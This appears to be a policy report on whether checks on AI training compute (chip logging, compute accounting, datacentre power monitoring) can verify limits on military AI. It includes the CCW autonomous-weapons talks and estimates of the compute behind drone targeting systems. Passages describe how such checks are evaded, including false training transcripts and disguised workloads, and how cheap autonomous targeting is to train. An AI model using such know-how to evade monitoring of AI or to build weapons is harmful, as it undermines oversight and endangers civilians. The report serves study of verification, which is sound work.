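# Verifying AI Development and Verifying AI Use: Can Checks on Training Limit Military AI?

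## What limits on training and limits on military use each cover

Most proposals to limit artificial intelligence address either how developers make a model or what armed forces do with it. Limits on development usually work by measuring the computing power used in training, which depends on facts about chips and data centres. Limits on military use mainly concern whether a machine may choose and attack a target without a person approving the strike, and they depend on facts about weapons, orders and the people who give them.

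Training is much easier to observe from outside than military use. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, in buildings that are hard to hide. A drone strike is over in minutes, and the military that carried it out holds most of the evidence. It would therefore be very helpful if inspectors could also learn something about military use by checking training. Whether they can depends on what happens between the training run and the attack.

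### One model from training to attack

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company builds a large model that handles text and images, and a defence ministry later adapts a copy to find vehicles in drone footage.

The company starts with pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large general dataset by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its outputs. Engineers measure the computing power (compute) this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, that gives about 6 × 1e11 × 2e13 = 1.2e25 FLOP (1e25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The company's model is a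 frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

Next the ministry gets a copy of the model. It might buy access, or the company might have released an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The ministry then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case the ministry's own labelled footage. If the footage is 100 million tokens, the same rule of thumb gives 6e19 FLOP, or 1/200,000 of the compute the company used.

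Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. It takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so each output requires almost no computation compared with training, although the total can be large for a service with many users. Inference can happen in a data centre or on the device that uses the result, which is called edge deployment. A model with 100 billion parameters would not fit on a small drone, so the ministry would have to send the video to a server or train a smaller model for the aircraft.

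A model cannot hurt anyone until engineers connect it to cameras, radios and perhaps a warhead. They can build a decision-support system, which proposes targets, plans or assessments to a human who formally decides, or an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The article also notes that many military drones leave every targeting decision to a remote operator, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

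The law of armed conflict governs the last stage, the attack. Whatever software it uses, the attacking side must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

Current wars provide examples throughout the later part of this path. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. It also reports that the Pentagon is using Claude, a commercial general-purpose model from Anthropic, in the war against Iran. It is much harder to establish how much a human decided in any particular strike, and public information is often not enough to do so.

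### Rules on training

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The best-known one in law is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP. The company in the example has just crossed this threshold. The Act does not forbid the training run, but the company must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can also argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

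The ministry's fine-tuning falls far below any such threshold. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. In this case the threshold would be 4e24 FLOP, tens of thousands of times what the ministry used.

The Act would not apply to the ministry's system in any case. It excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells its model to the public keeps its duties for that model even if an army is among the customers. But the army's own targeting system, built on a copy of the model, is outside the Act.

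In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 1e26 FLOP, ten times higher than the European one. Companies that trained a model above it had to tell the federal government about the training run, how they protected the model and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's law on frontier AI, which the governor signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold and counts later fine-tuning by the developer towards the total. That law also requires disclosure and safety procedures, and sets no maximum on training compute.

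Actual maximums on training compute exist only in proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects very advanced AI to be catastrophic, published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the European line, and under the ban the company in the example could not have trained its model. Such drafts are meant to address the danger of highly capable AI in general, and a ban on a training run would apply whether the developer intended the model for a chatbot or a missile.

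### Rules on military use

States have discussed autonomous weapons mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which Human Rights Watch (2026) describes as a treaty against weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate in their effects. The 1980 treaty has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, but after more than ten years of discussion it still has none on autonomous weapons.

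A Group of Governmental Experts did the detailed work and spent much of that time defining an autonomous weapon. The group's December 2025 draft, headed CCW GGE LAWS (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The description still applies if a human sets the target's parameters beforehand, or if someone could choose to use the system only to destroy equipment.

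The group changed the wording before it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the group understood the new paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's design purpose or primary function.

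He also distinguished systems by who picks the target. A system falls within the description if personnel name a class of targets and leave the system to select which objects to attack, but not if they have already chosen a particular enemy formation, because the targets are then a "specific group". On that reading, a drone that can only follow a tank its operator has marked would seem to fall outside, while a drone that can search a valley for any tank falls inside. The Ukrainian and Russian drones that use AI for the last 500 metres could fall on either side, depending on what else their software can do.

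"Capable" here describes the assembled weapon. Training gives a model its abilities, but a model that recognises tanks cannot engage one until somebody connects it to a weapon. The other agreed elements also mainly concern weapons and their use. In den Bosch listed them in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting that September: existing humanitarian law applies, humans must exercise control and judgement, and there are measures on responsibility. He also mentioned measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, so development gets some attention, but he mentioned no limit on computing power.

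The proposals for outright bans also depend on what a weapon targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and to limit the others to targeting objects that are military by nature. An inspector could look for evidence in the weapon that it was designed to target people, but its use against people can be observed only when it happens.

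### The review conference of November 2026

The next step was up to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Pressure for a treaty was considerable. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states, by the ICRC's count, had backed another resolution in the Assembly's First Committee that called for negotiating an instrument.

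When the conference ended on 21 November, the parties had agreed only to develop new rules within two years and left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed this, and all 128 parties had to agree because the convention decides by consensus.

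Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a non-committal process in which Russia or the United States can veto any binding rule. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more positive. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), she points out that a binding instrument is still possible. The experts' new mandate does let them recommend a binding protocol.

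Both descriptions fit the text. For verification, the loss of the phrase about prohibitions is probably more serious, because inspectors need a rule to compare conduct with. A binding instrument that only restated existing law would give them little more to work with than they have now.

Outside the convention, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states pledge, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, train their operators and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, around 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which also calls for human involvement and legal compliance. Neither text is binding, gives anyone a right to inspect or contains a compute threshold.

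### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

Verification means establishing whether a party complies with a rule, using evidence beyond the party's own word. People often also use the term for monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring means collecting information, such as a satellite photograph of a data centre or a log of which chips were running. It becomes part of verification when someone uses the information to judge compliance. Enforcement means responding to a breach, and it requires someone with the power and the will to act.

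The European threshold illustrates the difference between declaration, verification and enforcement. A company makes a declaration when it notifies the Commission that it has trained a model above 1e25 FLOP. The Commission would verify that declaration by comparing it with records that the company could not easily have falsified. It could then enforce the rules by fining the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

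The military side has much less of this. Nakamitsu regretted that procedural disputes had kept the November conference from even reviewing how parties implement the existing convention. Some governments have also objected in advance to the kind of access that verification would need. Before the experts adopted their report, Turkey put on record that nothing in it should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. It added that references to control and judgement should not imply constant direct human control of a weapon. Russia told the preparatory meeting that the forms and methods of human control are up to each state. Inspectors would be in a weak position without access to the code or an agreed standard of control to apply.

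### Coverage and specificity

Evidence about training can fill some of that gap if two conditions hold. These conditions are this report's own test, and none of the laws or proposals above uses them.

A check has coverage if every forbidden use depends on some step that the check would detect. A clean result then indicates that there was no forbidden use. A check has specificity if it distinguishes forbidden uses from permitted ones, so that a positive result indicates a forbidden use. For coverage, the check must nearly always register something when there is a forbidden use, and for specificity, it must rarely do so when there is none. If the check is equally likely to register something in both cases, its result is not evidence either way.

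For example, a campsite owner might ban campfires but allow cooking on the fixed grills, and try to enforce the ban by checking firewood receipts from the site shop. This check fails on coverage because a camper who brings logs from home can light a campfire without having a receipt. It fails on specificity because a camper who buys wood to cook on a grill gets the same receipt as someone planning a campfire.

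A check on training would miss a model that someone downloaded before the check began. It would also miss an autonomous weapon that runs on simple sensors and fixed rules, because building one involves no training at all.

Specificity can fail even when coverage is perfect. Suppose inspectors register all 40 of the world's large training runs in a given year, and armed forces put four of the resulting models to a forbidden use. The register includes every run that led to a violation, but each run on it has the same one in ten chance of being one of them, so the register doesn't help inspectors identify the four.

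Unlike a register, which only records training runs, a cap prevents runs above its limit and every use that depends on them, whether permitted or forbidden. States willing to lose the permitted uses would not need a check that distinguishes them from the forbidden ones. They would still need a check that covers the forbidden uses, because a cap on new models does not affect weapons that can be built without a new model.

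Where states want to keep the permitted uses, the experts' distinction based on who picks the target is a hard case for limits on training. Two drones may carry identical copies of a model, with the same training record, but run different software around it. One drone's software lets it attack only the tank its operator has marked, while the other's lets it attack any tank it finds.

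## How a limit on training compute is checked

Inspectors have to estimate training compute because they cannot measure it directly from a finished model. They can base the estimate on the model and its training data, or on the chips used for training and how long they ran. Under most proposed verification methods, inspectors would try to obtain both estimates from evidence that the developer cannot easily falsify, and then compare them.

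### Estimating the compute

The usual estimate from the model's side is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. This is the rule of thumb that gave 1.2e25 FLOP for the company's model.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. To produce an output, they multiply each parameter by an incoming value and add the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training program then measures the error in the output and works backwards through the model to find how to reduce it. This takes about four more operations per parameter, two to pass the error back to the preceding part of the model and two to calculate how the parameter itself should change.

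The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the operations that relate the tokens of a long text to each other. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N should include only the parameters in use. These details matter little for a run that is ten times over a limit, but they could determine whether a run close to the limit counts as exceeding it.

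Regulators also have to decide which stages of training count towards the limit. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds around 1 per cent to a model's training compute, and that many developers may fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The preamble to the EU's AI Act instead counts every activity meant to improve a model before its release. The choice probably matters more now than in 2024, because developers have since begun to use much more compute for the stages after pre-training.

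The hardware-based estimate of training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. For example, Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, an older data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA, performs 1.9e20 operations in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Chips are slower than this in real training runs because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

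NVIDIA's newer H100 can perform at most about 1e15 operations per second. If we assume that 40 per cent of that is useful work, the chip performs 4e14 × 86,400, or about 3.5e19, operations a day. A training run of 1e26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

At the same speed, training the company's model takes about 3,500 chips running for 100 days. In the same time, 290 chips would reach the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 1e24 FLOP. The ministry's fine-tuning takes a single chip about 42 hours.

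### Why a large run is easy to find

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling (again an assumption), 29,000 chips need about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. The operator has to supply that power, remove the heat and employ many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 contributors publicly credited by the developer for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice a large project, such as the people who build and maintain the data centre.

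All of this is less useful for checking a lower limit. The 290 chips that could reach 1e24 FLOP in 100 days fit into about 36 servers and draw around 400 kilowatts, which is not unusual for a commercial building. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for large-scale compute use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The European and Californian thresholds are within that range, but the institute's limit is below it. Verifying that limit would therefore require inspecting much smaller sites, and measuring more precisely, than these methods assume.

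### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system that much of the later work builds on. Chinchilla was a language model from 2022. Shavit's precedent was the inspection of nuclear facilities. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not use theirs for bombs.

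In Shavit's system, each chip keeps a record of its own work. At random moments the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, briefly interrupts the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that no altered copy would match. The developer also keeps a "training transcript", which contains the training data in order, the settings of the run and copies of the model from various points during training.

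An inspector can then pick a chip and ask which training run its record came from. To test the answer, the inspector takes two successive copies of the model from the transcript and repeats the training between them. If the result is close to the later copy, that part of the transcript is probably genuine. Even with a genuine transcript, the match won't be exact, because small hardware variations change the result.

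Developers would not want to hand over their data, so the test would run on a separate cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspector would learn only whether the transcript passed. A program on the same cluster can read N and D from the genuine transcript and compare 6ND with the limit.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and carries out a prohibited run of just under 1e25 FLOP. Shavit cautiously assumes that chips run at full speed, so the company needs only about 3,800 of them for a month. A randomly chosen chip then has a probability q of about 3.6 per cent of holding evidence of the run, because a few of the 3,800 will not have made a record in time. The probability that a sample of s chips contains no evidence at all is about

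(1 − q)^s

which falls below 10 per cent once inspectors have checked 63 chips. Over a year, Shavit arrives at 771 inspections for this company. For a run of 1.3e26 FLOP he needs only 60, since it would occupy nearly half the company's chips.

He also made an estimate for the whole world, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a training run of about 1e25 FLOP would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021, so the system seems feasible by that standard, at least if the chips record their work reliably.

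The numbers apply to runs that use at least twice the compute limit. Records from before a run crosses the limit are not evidence of a violation, and a run that stops just after crossing it leaves hardly any later records. Regulators could compensate by inspecting as if the limit were half as high.

Sampling also requires a list of who owns the chips. Shavit wanted governments to follow each chip from the factory to its owner and keep a directory. He thought this was feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023. But manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Some chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and no straightforward method could distinguish that work from training, so Shavit expected to exempt some of these chips. The test of the transcripts was also unfinished. Other researchers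 had already fooled early versions with false transcripts, and Shavit left finding a secure version to future work.

### Accounting for all the chips

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, broke the task down further. Organisations with large clusters would first declare, confidentially, which chips they own and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm four claims, which Baker and colleagues call subgoals:

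- The declared uses took place as the operator described them.
- The models, data and code in those declarations comply with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- No large undeclared clusters exist.

If all four are true, no large-scale violation has occurred. All four are necessary, because a state that wanted to cheat would do so wherever the checks were weakest.

Inspectors can confirm that a declared training run took place by repeating parts of its transcript, as Shavit proposed. They can then calculate whether the run complied with the compute limit. Confirming that the chips did nothing else is harder. For this, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the chip time for all confirmed uses and compare the total with the time available.

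For example, 10,000 chips provide 1 million chip-days over 100 days. An operator might declare one training run of 1.2e25 FLOP, which takes 347,000 chip-days, plus 560,000 chip-days of running models for customers and 50,000 of idle time and repairs. Confirming the customer work means verifying inference, which has its own difficulties. The remaining 43,000 chip-days are unexplained and could supply about 1.5e24 FLOP. That is much too little for a secret run above the European threshold, but enough for one above the institute's proposed limit.

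Measurement errors create the same kind of gap, and the gap is larger at larger sites. An operator with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, so a 1 per cent error is 365,000 chip-days, more than the company needed to train its entire model. Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chip to be imprecise, and think they are most suitable where a small share of undeclared compute is not a major concern.

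Checks must also cover clusters that nobody has declared. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute start from three policy goals in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024): locating the chips, verifying that nobody is using known chips for a large training run, and verifying that the results of model tests are authentic.

Inspectors would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller sites, but the supply chain for chips is narrow. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that they stay there. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images, infrared images and suppliers' records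 useful additions, but don't think any of them is conclusive.

For known chips, Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the connections between them. For instance, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow for efficient training across many groups. Inspectors could check the connections without looking at the developer's code.

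It is uncertain how long this would work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have already pre-trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are much smaller than the company's, but the method is improving. Ansari found no analysis of which connection speeds would prevent frontier training while allowing other legitimate work.

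### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six "layers". Each could in principle confirm all four claims, so if one failed, another might still work. The last column of the table below combines their assessment with the tests published in 2026.

| Layer | What it measures | What it would prove | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code, data and models that each chip processes | How a developer produced a model, and whether the chip did undeclared work | Basic versions exist; one pilot for model tests; doubtful against a hostile state |
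| Network taps | Data that chips exchange with each other or with the outside | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Designs only for AI verification |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Whether the chips did more work than the operator declared | Experiments on chips and in simulation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | That a violation took place; silence proves little | Established in other fields; could start soon |
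| Interviews | Whether the accounts of staff are consistent | That a declaration is false or incomplete | Established in other fields; could start soon |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and computer networks | That a violation took place, including at a hidden site | Established; needs no consent from the other state |

The three layers that depend on people could be ready soonest because they need no new technology, but their reliability is unclear. A state might involve only a few loyal people in a violation, and there could be even fewer potential witnesses if AI systems do more of the engineering. But people also make the technical methods harder to defeat, since anyone who tampers with chips or sensors on a large scale needs help.

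Security features in the chips offer the most direct view of the computation. Some chips already have confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data. The British government's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, to run confidential safety tests on a model. The pilot was a useful demonstration, but verifying months of training is much harder. Developers have also released a limited open-source prototype that signs certificates stating which code and data produced a model.

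Current products are probably not secure enough to withstand a hostile state that has the chips in its own buildings. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 alone in comparable security technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

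Separate devices avoid part of this problem because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out requirements for a network tap that records all traffic entering or leaving a data centre of 100,000 chips or more. The inspector would receive only hashes of the data. The tap is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of secret training out of the building, but it does not directly prevent the training. Inspectors would also need taps between the chips to observe the training, and manufacturers would have to redesign some of the surrounding hardware for complete coverage.

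The most concrete progress in 2026 was in measuring power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that needs only a meter for the whole facility. During a large training run, the chips calculate and then exchange their results about once a second. Power use rises and falls with this rhythm, which the program can follow even as the rhythm speeds up or slows down.

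When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected it in at least 96 per cent of five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run. A day contains 288 such recordings, so a site that never trained a large model would cause about three false alarms a day. Longer observation helps, and over a full day the program detected at least 87 per cent of runs with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent, even when the operator used the most successful method of hiding them that the researchers found.

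These results come from simulated power data, not a real data centre. The meter also responds to any other work with a similar pattern of power use. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. There is now a simulated rate, but inspectors would want it confirmed at a working facility before they accused anyone.

Other researchers have tried to identify a chip's workload from measurements taken on or near the chip. Kimpson and colleagues describe a test by Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used measurements from the chip itself and identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent for the hardest workloads when the experimenters disguised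 them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests declared workloads against the current drawn by a real NVIDIA H200 chip.

Inspectors could not verify a compute limit just by recognizing training, even if they did so perfectly. If they know that a cluster was training for 100 days, they still don't know whether it produced one model with 1e26 FLOP or ten models with 1e25 each. To find out, they need the training transcripts, or counters in the chips that count operations.

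These are also among the least developed methods. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms based on the published literature. Physical inspections and coarse power monitoring are possible now, and a chip registry could follow soon. Reliable counters in the chips and proofs of training still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years until enough chips have them. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the methods they reviewed need years of work, although physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology.

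For now, governments mostly rely on what companies tell them. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical way to verify the training compute that developers report. A state verifying a treaty today would probably have to begin with inspectors, chip counts, interviews and its own intelligence services.

### What a passed check certifies

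If the technical methods work and the company in the example passes every check, the inspectors know that its training run took about 1.2e25 FLOP on known chips, and that those chips had no time left for another large run. They can also link the finished model to that run.

The check establishes the size and origin of the training run, but not its purpose. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds, but only as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely.

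Inspectors with access to a transcript could examine more than its size. Baker and colleagues mention a possible rule against specialising frontier models for military purposes, which inspectors might verify by looking for weapons data in the training set. They add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, and a check on large-scale training would not necessarily detect it.

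The company's transcript would also pass such a test, because the ministry used its drone footage only later, on its own copy of the model. Shavit explicitly leaves small-scale training and fine-tuning out of his system, and his example of the harm they can do is computer vision for terrorists' drones. He also accepts that people can copy a finished model without anyone noticing. The ministry's 42 hours on one chip would not change the company's certificate.

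## How much computing military AI systems need

The ministry's 42 hours on one chip is probably more computing than it took to train the software in many of the drones now flying over Ukraine. Other military systems depend on models at least as large as the company's. It helps to sort military AI into four classes by what the software does:

- Onboard guidance recognises targets through the weapon's own camera, or steers the weapon through the last part of its flight.
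- Data fusion combines footage, sound, messages and other reports, and ranks what deserves attention, including possible targets.
- Language models summarise intelligence and draft plans.
- Agents carry out many steps by themselves, in cyber operations or in directing groups of drones.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these systems need extra oversight if they meet two criteria. First, the system cannot function without machine-learning methods that bring specific risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, at least one function that needs those methods contributes to a decision to use lethal force, or to advice about such a decision, with or without human supervision.

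The criteria can apply to all four classes, including the decision-support systems that fall outside the Geneva description of an autonomous weapon. The criteria exclude older weapons such as the Israeli Harpy, which has used simple tracking to home in on radar signals since the 1980s. Neither criterion involves compute, and the list of 26 military systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled contains no compute figures. Militaries rarely publish such figures, so estimates have to come from similar civilian models.

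### Training a target detector

A detector is a neural network that draws a box around each object in an image and names the object. Its training compute is roughly

operations per image × 3 × number of images × number of passes

A training step takes about three times as many operations as running the model, the same ratio used in the 6ND formula. Training a detector that needs 80 billion operations to process an image, using 118,000 images for 300 passes, therefore takes 8e10 × 3 × 1.18e5 × 300, or about 8.5e18 FLOP.

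These inputs are close to those of published detectors. Ultralytics, which makes the free YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 detectors, lists about 79 billion operations per image for the medium-sized YOLOv8. The 118,000 images are the training set of COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs, and Ultralytics trained YOLOv5 on them for 300 passes. Developers on both sides of the war in Ukraine use this software. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* cites YOLOv8 as an example of the free software behind much of Ukraine's visual AI, and a Russian drone called the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5.

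The result is about 12 million times smaller than 1e26 FLOP and 118,000 times smaller than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 1e24 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, one chip would finish the training in about six hours. Small networks often use a chip less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed the training would take about two and a half days.

The comparison would hold even if the inputs were badly wrong. A network ten times as large, trained on ten times as many images, would need 8.5e20 FLOP, which is still less than 1/100,000 of 1e26. Retraining the original detector from scratch every day for a year would use about 3.1e21 FLOP. Even a separate compute limit for military AI would have to be below 1e19 FLOP to cover a single training run of the original detector.

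### Guidance in the Russia-Ukraine war

Running the detector also takes little computing power. At 30 images a second, it needs 2.4 trillion operations per second. According to TechSpot, one version of NVIDIA's palm-sized Jetson Orin computer costs $249 and can perform up to 67 trillion simple operations per second. The detector would use about 4 per cent of that computer's top speed.

Many drones use less computing power. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells vision modules for about $70, according to the Kyiv Independent, and a journalist's account in the AI Incident Database describes autonomous functions running on off-the-shelf microcomputers like the Raspberry Pi. Such hardware needs smaller networks, which also take less compute to train. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank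 CSIS, found that Ukrainian developers deliberately train small models on small datasets to suit such hardware.

In the most common arrangement, a pilot selects the target and the drone flies the final stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of The Fourth Law's TFL-1 system near Kyiv. The pilot flew the drone towards a car driven by an employee, selected the car and waited for a red flash that meant the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone followed the car by itself. The system takes over for at most the last 500 metres, using a network trained on hours of combat footage.

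Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, uses simpler tracking software. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator locks on to an object, and the software follows whatever stands out by contrast and movement, without recognising what it is. This kind of tracking may need little or no training. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone.

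Both sides want these systems because jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, usually close to the target. According to CSIS's Ukraine report, manually flown drones succeed 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and drones with autonomous navigation succeed 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The report relies on interviews with military officials and manufacturers, who have reasons to be optimistic, but a large improvement is plausible when jamming causes most of the failures.

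Some drones also appear to select targets themselves. Russia's V2U carries a Jetson Orin and searches for targets with its detector. Early examples had a modem, but those that Ukrainian forces recovered in October and November 2025 had no communication equipment. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system.

The best-documented attack took place in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, but the drone selected the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. It crashed into a wall on the way. Because people chose only the place, the attack is close to the line that in den Bosch drew in Geneva.

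Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, although NVIDIA confirmed from photographs that modules recovered from two such drones were Jetson Orins. The module alone proves little. Ukrainian military intelligence found one in a Russian cruise missile and said only that it "may indicate" AI (*DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*), and the German-designed Vector reconnaissance drone carries the same type of computer. A missing antenna rules out a remote pilot, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The software is the strongest evidence, because the drone's module was not encrypted and Ukrainian officials say they could read which types of target the drone had been trained to attack.

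Few drones seem to select their own targets yet. A module that the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries began selling for its drones in 2026 highlights possible targets but homes in on one only after the operator confirms the attack, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*.

Russia built all this without being a leader in AI. CSIS reports that Russia plans to expand its national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflop to 1 exaflop (1e18 operations per second) by 2030. Running at full speed, the 0.073 exaflop of capacity would take about 43 years to reach 1e26 FLOP and about two minutes to train the detector. AI chips can do more operations per second than such figures suggest because they use less precise arithmetic, but that shortens both times by the same factor.

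### Combining data and ranking targets

Ukraine's military receives tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day, and its Delta system shows the results on a shared digital map. Avengers, a team in the defence ministry, builds the models that analyse drone footage. The team found that many small models, each for a particular kind of footage, were much more accurate than one comprehensive model. The software ranks video streams by how much is happening in them. In March 2025 people still did most of the analysis, but CSIS expected that systems that propose a ranked list of targets would soon follow.

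Other militaries have gone further with target selection. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to find targets. It also describes the American Maven Smart System, which began as a set of image-recognition networks.

If Delta used 100 models, each trained with as much compute as the detector, training them all would take 8.5e20 FLOP. A total between 1e19 and 1e21 FLOP seems reasonable for the image models in such a system. This estimate is less certain than the one for a single drone, because the number of models is a guess and a military can connect a large language model to the same data.

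Running these systems can require more computing than training them. Applying the detector to 1,000 live video streams takes 2.4e15 operations per second, which requires six H100-class chips. Within an hour, this uses more compute than training the detector did. This is probably why the Ukrainian team reserves some of its automated analysis for footage that people find hard to interpret.

### Why data can be scarcer than compute

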